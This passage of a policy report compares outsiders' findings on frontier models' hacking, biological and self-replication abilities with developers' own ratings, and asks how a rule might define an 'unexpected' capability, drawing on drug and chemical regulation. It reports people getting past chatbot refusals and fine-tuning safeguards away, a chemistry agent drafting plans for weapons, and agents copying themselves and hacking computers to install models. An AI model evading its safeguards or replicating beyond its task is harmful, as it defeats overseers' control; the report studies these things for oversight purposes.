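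The agent also typically needed fewer steps to produce an exploit, 17 instead of 24. In one class of flaw, the share of findings that were false alarms fell from 18% to zero, while the number of findings almost doubled. In another class, GPT-5 sometimes produced invalid exploits that XBOW's checking program accepted, so XBOW may have slightly overestimated the improvement there.

XBOW compared GPT-5 with the mixture of Sonnet and Gemini, and its announcement gives no score for o3, so it did not directly test OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 as level with o3. But De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they had got little benefit from o3 and that the mixture was their best engine up to that point. If so, o3 presumably scored no more than about 55% on the same benchmark, and GPT-5 would be at least 24 percentage points ahead of it in XBOW's software, despite being level with it in OpenAI's tests.

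We would expect this pattern if GPT-5 could use something in XBOW's scaffold that o3 could not. But the tasks also differed. OpenAI's challenges included codebreaking and taking programs apart, whereas XBOW tests web applications, so GPT-5 might have improved more at attacking websites than at other kinds of hacking. Testing both models with each scaffold on the same tasks would settle the question.

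De Moor and Ziegler suspected that GPT-5 had a better way of working than earlier reasoning models, which often spent a long time theorising about a website before looking at it. GPT-5 explored and planned at the same time, and it could write long sequences of commands without making mistakes. XBOW's coordinator may also have made up for the main model's tendency to make shorter attempts, a weakness that OpenAI had noticed.

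Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* is more cautious. Its testers saw GPT-5 find creative, effective solutions, but also saw it identify the right next step and then not take it. They judged the model smarter than its predecessors but still not a dependable tool for attackers. OpenAI had asked Irregular to do the evaluation, so neither company was disinterested.

The two assessments can both be right. A model that often gives up on good ideas may do poorly in a single attempt, but this matters much less when software has it try again from another angle and discards whatever doesn't work. The difficulty of the targets also matters. An unreliable model can be useful to an attacker who will accept any vulnerable website, but probably not to one who needs to get into a particular well-defended network. GPT-5 had failed every one of Irregular's hard challenges.

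De Moor and Ziegler argued that OpenAI had measured what GPT-5 could do without human help, but that in practice software could provide that help. An attacker with a similar system would not have needed a skilled person to guide the model at every step. De Moor and Ziegler said they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and they did not argue that GPT-5 belonged in the High category.

OpenAI became more cautious over the following months, though it gave its newer models as the reason. In December 2025, it warned that upcoming models were likely to pose a High risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It had seen a significant increase in hacking ability, particularly because models could work longer on their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges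 rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it would now plan as though each new model could reach High. Like the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues had suggested two years earlier, this allows for tests that underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI first applied its High-level safeguards for hacking to a general-purpose model released in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

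### GPT-5 in live competitions

In November 2025, three months after GPT-5's release, the research group Palisade published *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), which tested the model in three live capture-the-flag competitions without special software. The researchers pasted each challenge into ChatGPT and asked for a solution, or used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When ChatGPT's first answer failed, they showed it the error message so it could correct the mistake.

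GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in the most prestigious of three hacking competitions, placing between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two. The organisers wrote new challenges for these events, so the model could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI's own tests had used challenges that were already public.

GPT-5's rankings are based on few tasks, since it solved ten challenges in total across the three events. The speed comparisons also somewhat overstate its advantage. On one codebreaking challenge, GPT-5 took 35 minutes, while the fastest team took 25 minutes and the median team took almost six hours. But the teams' times were counted from when the organisers published the challenge, so they included any time spent on other problems.

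Reworr and colleagues compared GPT-5 with people, whereas OpenAI had described the model's hacking ability relative to its earlier models and its own thresholds. GPT-5, which was available to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, could do better than roughly nine out of ten teams in serious competitions. A reader could easily have taken OpenAI's phrase "comparable to o3" to mean mediocre. Reworr and colleagues didn't enter o3 or any other model, so their results cannot show whether GPT-5 was an improvement, but they are compatible with OpenAI's finding that the two were about equal.

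The group used GPT-5 Pro, a setting that spends extra computation on each answer, for the three challenges it analysed in detail. OpenAI had considered its safety results for the ordinary reasoning model a good guide to Pro, and its card gives no hacking scores for Pro. This may explain some of the difference between the group's impression and OpenAI's.

Competitions leave out much of what a real attacker has to do, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. Reworr and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems still needed scaffolds and human guidance to turn individual exploits into a full operation.

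### What a test of GPT-5.6 Sol revealed about GPT-5.5

By 2026, evaluators were testing models on real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current software and devices as sold, with their normal defences and no planted flaws. The model gets an objective but no advice about where to look. OpenAI worked with Irregular to test GPT-5.6 Sol this way, and it solved 19 of 197 challenges.

The low success rate is a little misleading, because each success meant breaking into a product that people use. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found an unknown flaw in a popular database system that would typically take an experienced specialist several days to find and exploit. It found another in several current phone models, including phones with the latest security updates. In a third case, a program's developers had added a fix to their code 55 minutes before the test began. Within five hours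 of the fix, the model had built a working exploit for the version without it. Users had to wait four days for the next release. Irregular reported all the flaws to the companies or developers responsible.

Because GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, Irregular concluded that the ability already existed in the older generation. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also performed similarly on Irregular's narrower tests. Both solved all 22 medium and hard challenges at least once, and their average success rates differed by no more than two percentage points in any category. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly stronger overall, but each success cost the same as or slightly more than it did with GPT-5.5.

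In this case, an evaluation of a new model revealed what an older one could already do. This could happen again whenever evaluators introduce a better test. A developer that runs the test only on its next model may think an ability is new when customers have had it for months. Testing the older model too takes relatively little work and can correct the mistake.

Irregular ran these tests without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers, and reported the success rate of the best scaffold it tried. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could have done with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had been applying High-level safeguards to general-purpose models since GPT-5.4, so the results also don't suggest that it had sold GPT-5.5 without the right protections. Irregular also found that GPT-5.6 Sol still struggled with well-defended targets and long operations.

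In XBOW's later tests, GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. GPT-5.5 also did better without a program's source code than an earlier version had done with it. That result is more relevant to real attacks, because attackers usually don't have the source code of the website they are attacking.

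The same tests covered cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Ziegler told CyberScoop that open models got lost in long, complicated hacking tasks half a year earlier, but could now complete many of them. Because these models cost so little, users could run them for longer and sometimes outperform the best models. Outsiders who test only the newest and most expensive model may therefore miss the ones attackers are most likely to use.

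In the table, the delay is the time between the model's release and the publication of the finding.

| Tested by | Model and task | OpenAI's earlier assessment | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 on test websites | No better than existing tools at exploiting flaws | Hacked 11 of 15 | 11 months |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 on known software flaws | As above | Exploited 13 of 15 with a description, 1 without | 13 months |
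| Heelan | o3 on Linux code | Below High | Found one unknown flaw in 100 runs | 5 weeks |
| de Moor and Ziegler | GPT-5 in XBOW's software | Level with o3, below High | 79% on XBOW's benchmark, up from 55% with other models | 8 days |
| Reworr and colleagues | GPT-5 in three competitions | As above | Beat about 90% of teams | 3 months |
| Irregular | GPT-5.5 on real products | High-level safeguards in use since GPT-5.4 | Found the same most severe flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol | Emerged in the test of its successor |

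## Biological, chemical and autonomy findings by outsiders

Outsiders can't safely test models' biological and chemical abilities as directly as their hacking abilities, so they have mostly studied the advice that models give. It is much harder to tell whether that advice makes the person who reads it more dangerous.

### A chemistry agent built on GPT-4

In April 2023, four weeks after GPT-4's release, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent that used GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and run them on laboratory equipment. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the model web search, equipment manuals, a place to run code, and control of a robot that measures and mixes liquids. In the hardest test, the agent looked up two standard reactions, chose suitable ingredients from those available,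 calculated the quantities and wrote the robot's instructions. It got the name of one device wrong, consulted the manual and corrected itself. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had made the intended products.

The researchers also gave the agent 11 requests to make controlled drugs or chemical weapons, but did not carry out any of the resulting plans. In four cases (36%), the agent produced a plan and began looking up how to carry it out. It refused the other seven requests, five of them only after finding more information about the substance through a web search. Boiko and colleagues thought that such refusals would be easy to get around.

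The harmless experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 could do routine chemistry in a well-prepared laboratory. OpenAI's document on the model included a chemistry example, but nothing that went this far. The four dangerous plans are weaker evidence, since nobody knows whether they would have worked. The agent also made mistakes on harmless tasks, such as leaving part of the molecule out of its plan for an artificial sweetener. The study had no comparison group working without the model, so it did not measure uplift. OpenAI could still tighten the model's refusals for every customer if it was worried, because it had kept control of GPT-4's weights.

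### Two early exercises in biology

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a one-hour class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people with no scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. By the end of the hour, the chatbots had suggested four viruses, explained in outline how scientists make them, and pointed to suppliers and published laboratory instructions. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with tricks they found online, while the third met no refusals.

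Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. But they wrote that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process, and the chatbots had failed to mention an important requirement for making one of the four viruses. They described the class as a qualitative exercise without detailed records. They did not compare the chatbots' answers with any developer's test results, so the exercise can't be said to contradict them.

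Some of the same researchers then studied open-weight models. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and seek help from two versions of Meta's Llama 2 in obtaining a historical pandemic virus. They chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity. One version was Meta's own, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to remove its refusals, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

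Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, and the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information they needed, although one came very close. The model's invented facts and references wasted a lot of their time.

This was mainly a safeguard failure. Gopal and colleagues found that Meta's version had the same knowledge and would reveal it to a user who worked hard enough to get past the refusals. The extra virology training made no noticeable difference. The study showed that someone could fine-tune the refusals away for about $200, compared with an estimated $3–6 million to train a model of that size. Other people had published "uncensored" copies of a smaller Llama 2 within two days of its release, and Meta had no way to recall them.

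A blog post, *Propaganda or Science*, argued that papers on this subject offered an illusion of evidence and were closer to advocacy than science. That seems too harsh, but neither exercise had a comparison group using only a search engine, so neither could show that the chatbots gave any uplift. OpenAI and the think tank RAND soon ran studies that included such a group. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and RAND reached a similar conclusion. But Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one study tested the ability to write a plan and the other the ability to find information, so neither tested whether anyone could make anything.

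### Expert knowledge and practical skill

By 2025, the best models knew much more. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published that year, asks about practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague or an AI model. They averaged 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The score was low partly because each question lists several statements, and anyone who fails to pick out all the true ones gets no credit.

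The test added a comparison with specialists to work developers had already begun. Anthropic, for instance, had run its own trials of how much its models helped novices with biological weapons. Developers now use the outsiders' test themselves. In November 2026, Beam's developers reported their model's results on it and warned that it measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

Brent and McKelvey made a stronger claim in their 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They questioned three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B) about how to produce a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. They said this challenged claims that such models posed minimal risk, and argued that existing safety assessments gave too much weight to tacit knowledge, the skill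 that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words.

Brent and McKelvey's main counterexample was the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who made explosives in 2011 without any scientific training. He learned largely from the internet and kept notes on the problems he encountered. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their RAND paper, reports that they considered this chemistry more complex than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses. They also tried to break practical skill into separate abilities, each of which a model could explain in words.

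Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, argues the opposite in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, though without naming the RAND paper. The Soviet Union once sent detailed instructions and samples for a biological weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, where staff needed five years to produce it. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some skills belong to a team or an organisation, so no individual could write them all down. A beginner also can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

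The two sides partly mean different things by "tacit knowledge". The RAND paper stops counting knowledge as tacit once somebody has put it into words, so a model that can describe every step removes the barrier almost by definition. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples come from state programmes that produced weapons on a large scale, a much bigger task than recovering a virus in a laboratory. A review co-written by Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere was also sceptical. It found the research on AI and biological risk immature and often speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models of the time. Researchers can at least test whether beginners can use a model's advice.

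### What beginners managed with a model's help

Two studies published in February 2026 did so, using models from around the middle of 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew which group they were in.

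The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were evidently not getting all they could from the models, so a study of beginners can underestimate uplift, just as a developer's test can underestimate capability. Almost 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. A developer's ability to restrict a closed model is less useful if the restrictions rarely stop users.

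Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI models in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, they attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The participants had no human guidance and had to find their own methods and materials. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the central sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

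The models seemed to help a little with individual tasks. People who used them had higher success rates on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that using a model multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

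These results support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of beginners in a laboratory, at least for the models of 2025. They also show why it is hard to infer uplift from a test like the Virology Capabilities Test, since models of the generation that outscored experts on it barely helped novices in the laboratory. But only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test trained biologists, who worried Brent and McKelvey too. Newer models are stronger, and some can operate specialist software for their users. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could take the first steps with biological design software, which might reduce the expertise a malicious user needs.

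### Models that copy themselves

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had copied themselves. The researchers put the models into a scaffold that let them run commands and made them plan three steps ahead. They told each model to create a running copy of itself on the same machine and then left it alone. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own server.

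Pan and colleagues contrasted this with reports from OpenAI and Google, which had given their own models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. But Pan and colleagues didn't test either company's models. A model whose weights stay on its developer's servers can't fully copy itself from outside. The researchers cited no claim about self-replication from Meta or Alibaba, so they hadn't shown that any developer was wrong about its own model. They argued that stronger models should be able to replicate themselves too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

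The task was also easier than the title suggests. The published log of one successful run shows that the agent started in a folder already containing the model's weights and launch scripts. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the ability "rather trivial", since it mostly involved copying and starting files. METR's standard for autonomous replication is much higher, because the model must also earn money to pay for computing power. In another experiment, the agent copied itself before being shut down, but only because the researchers had added code telling it to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) adds that a high success rate at self-replication does not by itself establish a high risk, because an agent might not do it without instructions.

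In a more demanding experiment in May 2026, Palisade tested whether agents could break into a series of computers, install a working model on each and continue from there. The success rate was about 5% with Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and 81% with the later Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described this as the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, although Pan and colleagues had made the same claim about their own work 17 months earlier. The target computers all had deliberate security flaws. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using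 such agents than about a model escaping by itself.

### How long a finding can still lead to restrictions

Pan and colleagues suggested training models to refuse instructions to replicate. That could help with future models, but Meta and Alibaba could not apply it to copies of Llama and Qwen that people had already downloaded.

In 2026, government institutes published tests of several Chinese open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 three weeks after its June release and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. This finding concerns safeguards and doesn't show how much the answers would help anyone. CAISI rated the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. It put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months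 behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Because the gap between closed and open models is so short, an ability that outsiders find in a closed model may well appear in an open one within a year. Restricting access to the closed model would then only delay access to that ability.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered the model's hacking ability, not biology. Until the weights were out, Moonshot could in principle have delayed them in response to a worrying result.

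### How often outsiders contradicted a developer

The table combines these cases with the hacking findings. A finding counts as a conflict if it is hard to reconcile with something a developer had said about the model's ability or risk.

| Finding | Models | Conflict with an earlier statement? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, websites | GPT-4 | Yes, but without testing rival tools | No |
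| Fang and colleagues, known flaws | GPT-4 | Yes, but with a later version of the model | No |
| Heelan | o3 | No, OpenAI had not tested this | No |
| de Moor and Ziegler | GPT-5 | Yes, but on different tasks | No |
| Reworr and colleagues | GPT-5 | No, added a comparison with people | No |
| Irregular | GPT-5.5 | No, added a harder test | No |
| Boiko and colleagues | GPT-4 | No, went beyond a published example | No |
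| Soice and colleagues | Several chatbots | No, compared with no statement | Some |
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2 | No, mainly a safeguard failure | Yes |
| Götting and colleagues | Several models | No, added a comparison with specialists | Not the top scorer |
| Brent and McKelvey | Three models from 2024 | Yes, but about how to interpret the risk | One of three |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | No, the cited claims were about other models | Yes |

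By this count, four of the 12 findings conflict with a developer's statement, and each of the four is open to dispute. Most of the other eight gave the public information that the developer had not discussed. Somebody else might classify one or two differently, but outsiders in these 12 cases never got a much higher score by repeating a developer's own test on the same model. They nearly always tried something the developer had not.

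This list also includes only published findings. Researchers who try to get more out of a model and fail have little to publish, and criminals who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. The published record is probably least complete in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence and safety assessments concerning biological weapons stay confidential, and that the law often prohibits testing. The proportion of four in 12 therefore can't show how often developers' ratings are wrong, but it does suggest that a rule covering only contradictions of a published claim would have missed most of the findings on this list.

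## What makes a capability unexpected

De Moor and Ziegler presented their GPT-5 result as the discovery of a hidden ability. They also pointed out that OpenAI had warned in the system card that better software around the model could raise its scores. The result would have surprised someone who had read only the scores, but perhaps not someone who took the warning seriously.

Whether a capability is unexpected depends on what someone expected beforehand. If a law required developers to report unexpected capabilities, the same finding could be reportable or not depending on whose expectations counted. The law would therefore need to specify a baseline document that states what was expected.

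### Whose expectation counts

The developer knows the most about the model, but it also has an interest in whether a capability counts as unexpected. If an unexpected capability leads to a report and perhaps an investigation, the company will be tempted to say afterwards that it had expected the capability. Its staff may even believe this, because most things look more predictable in hindsight.

Drug regulators have had a similar problem. When a participant in a drug trial has a serious reaction, somebody has to decide whether it was expected. *Reference Safety Information for Clinical Trials* (Naeem, 2016) describes an inspection by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. The organisation it inspected had left this decision to the doctors leading the research, and nobody had clearly identified the list of expected reactions. Doctors disagreed about whether the same reaction was expected, and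 many reports never reached the regulator. Naeem explains that a reaction that isn't listed in an approved document counts as unexpected, even if a doctor has seen it before and isn't worried.

Using the regulator's own expectation as the standard would raise fewer suspicions, but that expectation depends largely on what the developer has disclosed. The regulator would also need to record it so that later officials know what it was.

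Informed outsiders can be badly wrong about when AI will gain a capability. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of them predicted it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

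Outsiders have also expected too much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues later published. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%. Both groups were small, so some of the difference between them may be chance. But if 25% of the novices had succeeded, the result would have been surprisingly high to a typical superforecaster and surprisingly low to a typical virologist.

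A regulator could record a panel's forecast before each release and use that as the baseline. It would then learn when the panel was surprised, but not necessarily whether the developer's tests had missed anything.

### Four things a developer might have said

Suppose a developer tests Model M on 20 hacking tasks in a basic scaffold, and it solves 5. After the release, outsiders build a better scaffold and test M on 20 more tasks from the same collection, and it solves 14.

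Twenty tasks is a small sample, so we should first check whether luck could explain the difference. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the success rates that are compatible with a result. If p is the share of tasks solved, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for 5 out of 20 is (0.346 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or about 11% to 47%. For 14 out of 20, it is about 48% to 85%. The intervals don't overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Whether the result contradicts the developer depends on what the developer had said.

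| Developer's statement before release | What would contradict it | Does 14 out of 20 contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test score: "M solved 5 of 20 tasks in a plain scaffold" | A clearly different score under the same conditions | No, although it far exceeds the score |
| Claim of inability: "M cannot solve the hard tasks without human help" | One genuine success on a hard task without help | Yes, if M solved a hard one |
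| Forecast range: "With better scaffolds, M could solve up to 60%" | A success rate clearly above 60% | Not clearly |
| Threshold not reached: "M is below our High level for hacking" | Evidence that M meets the definition of High | Only if the tasks measure what the definition describes |

A test score records what happened under particular conditions, so a better result with a different scaffold doesn't make it false. But people reasonably use scores to predict what a model will do elsewhere, and M's score was a poor guide. A rule that used scores as baselines would have to specify how much a later result must differ from the score before it has to be reported. The developer's own margin of error may not be a suitable threshold. OpenAI calculated the margins of error in GPT-5's system card by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warned that they could be too narrow for small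 sets of problems. If a rule covered every result outside such a margin, developers would have to report some that were due to chance.

A claim of inability is easier to contradict because one counterexample is enough. Developers tend to word such claims narrowly. When OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's main reasoning model was "unable to solve any of the cyber range scenarios unaided", it meant five particular simulated networks, and a break-in on a sixth would not have contradicted the statement. Broader claims need much more support. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify that an AI system is safe, recommends that they demonstrate a large margin of safety before relying on a model's inability to do something, because later improvements in scaffolds might make a harmless model dangerous.

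A developer who gives a forecast range says in advance how much better the model might do when others use it. Outsiders got M to solve 14 out of 20 tasks, or 70%, which is above the forecast of 60%, but a model with a true success rate of 60% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. If M had solved 140 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval would be about 63% to 76%, and the forecast would look too low.

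*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) made forecasts of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a programming benchmark in the paper's simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold reached 62.2%. The paper therefore predicted that the leading models of January 2026 would score 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. A score of 80% with an elaborate scaffold should not have surprised anyone relying on the forecast, but the same score with a simple scaffold would have been far above the prediction.

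For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the two predictions were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. A narrow range can therefore simply mean that few people have tried to get more out of the models. The forecasts also left out possible gains from giving models much more computation.

A model can improve a lot without contradicting a statement that it is below a threshold. M could go from 25% to 70% and still be below High. A precautionary rating, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5 in biology, is even harder to contradict. If outsiders had later proved that GPT-5 met the definition of High, they would have confirmed that OpenAI was right to be cautious, so a rule about unexpected capabilities might not have covered their finding.

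### When the developer said nothing

Some findings, like Heelan's discovery of a Linux flaw with o3, concern an ability that the developer never tested.

If a rule counts a capability as unexpected only when it contradicts what the developer has said, then nothing in an untested area can be unexpected, and developers have a reason to test and publish less. It seems better to treat any dangerous capability as unexpected unless the developer has described it. No developer can describe everything, so this would cover many findings, and the rule would need a fairly strict definition of "dangerous" to keep the number manageable.

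A developer could also estimate the chance that its testing missed something. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for failures, such as an agent deleting an important database. The developer runs the system on tasks typical of its expected use and records each failure, noting whether it is of a new kind. From this record, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can check the limit after every test and stop testing when it is low enough, without invalidating the calculation.

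This limit would not work well as a baseline for capability discoveries. The method relies on the developer knowing how people will use the system, but outsiders usually discover a capability by doing something the developer hadn't tried. Also, if the chance of a new kind of failure is one in 10,000 per session, one is almost certain to occur within a million sessions, so a single new failure wouldn't show that the developer's estimate was wrong.

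But Li and colleagues also suggest a practical test of novelty that a regulator could borrow. They would let a developer count a failure as new if existing fixes would not deal with it. Similarly, a regulator can ask whether existing safeguards are adequate for a capability, even if nobody made a prediction about it.

### When the developer said the score was a lower bound

Taken literally, OpenAI's warning that GPT-5's capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds" means that no higher score could ever be unexpected.

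Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one, because testers can't reliably tell whether they have seen the model's best performance. They cite a benchmark for exploiting a common type of memory flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

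A caveat that the original 5% was a lower bound would have been accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the later score had been 10%, so readers could not have used it to decide how worried to be. The caveat applies to every test of this kind, so it adds no information about the particular model. It would be strange if a developer could avoid reporting a dangerous capability by including a sentence that is true of all models.

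The caveat can still be a useful reason for caution. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and leaving conservative safety margins when making decisions. If M's developer stated its margin, for instance by writing that M might solve 60% of the tasks with better scaffolds, outsiders could compare their results with that figure. A rule could ignore any caveat without such an estimate.

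A developer might respond by writing that M could perhaps solve all the tasks. It should then have to explain why it chose safeguards suited to a model that solves a quarter of them.

### How drug regulators define the word

US drug law's definition of "unexpected" deals with much of this problem. A company testing an experimental drug normally gives the doctors an investigator brochure that describes the drug's known risks. Under 21 CFR 312.32 (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*), a reaction is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or doesn't list it at the specificity or severity observed. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If it mentions only strokes, a stroke caused by a travelling blood clot is unexpected because it is more specific. If there is no brochure, the reaction is compared with the risk information elsewhere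 in the company's application.

The company must tell the regulator about a reaction that is serious, unexpected and plausibly caused by the drug within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. It must also report any clinically important increase in the rate of a serious reaction above the listed rate. Such an increase is the nearest equivalent to M's improvement from 25% to 70%.

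Under the definition, a reaction also counts as unexpected until the brochure says it happens with this particular drug, even if the brochure mentions that it happens with that class of drugs or could be anticipated from the drug's chemistry. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's caveat would not make XBOW's result expected, because the caveat is a warning about language models in general. OpenAI would have had to write that GPT-5 itself might be able to attack websites that successfully.

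Similarly, the UK regulator's *Reference Safety Information (RSI) for Clinical Trials* (MHRA, 2021) does not accept "not known" as the frequency of an expected reaction, because nobody could then tell whether the reaction had become more common.

Regulators make it harder for a drug company to avoid reports by listing every reaction it can think of. In the UK, the MHRA must approve the list and any changes to it, and the company must justify each entry and consider whether its precautions are sufficient. Fatal reactions count as unexpected unless the approved list explicitly includes them. According to the Belgian medicines agency, AFMPS, European guidance also says that the relevant section of the brochure should contain only expected serious reactions. Whether a reaction was expected depends on the version in force when it began, so a company can't avoid a report by adding the reaction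 later.

Companies still make mistakes with these lists despite all the rules. The MHRA reported in 2021 that in about two years it had found critical failings in how eight organisations used them, and Naeem had seen problems with them at almost every inspection.

AI developers would find it harder to write such a list. Drug companies describe reactions in the terms of a standard medical dictionary, so software can often check whether a reaction is listed. AI capabilities have no agreed dictionary, and people could disagree about whether "exploits flaws in web applications" covers breaking into a phone. A drug trial also fixes the dose and the type of patient, but anyone who uses a model can choose the scaffold and the budget, so a list for M would have to state those conditions along with each ability. Much of M's list would also have to be predictions, whereas a drug's list can draw on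 reactions that doctors have already seen.

A drug reaction also harms a patient, whereas outsiders can discover a capability without harming anyone. A closer match is another provision of the US rule, which requires companies to report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people exposed to the drug, even if somebody else did the tests. These findings don't have to be unexpected.

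### Whether a rule needs the word at all

US chemical law does not make reporting depend on whether a risk was unexpected, so nobody has to work out what the company had predicted. Companies that make, process or distribute a chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk. According to the EPA, they are exempt if the agency has already "been adequately informed". Its guidance allows 30 days for a report. The EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* page defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur.

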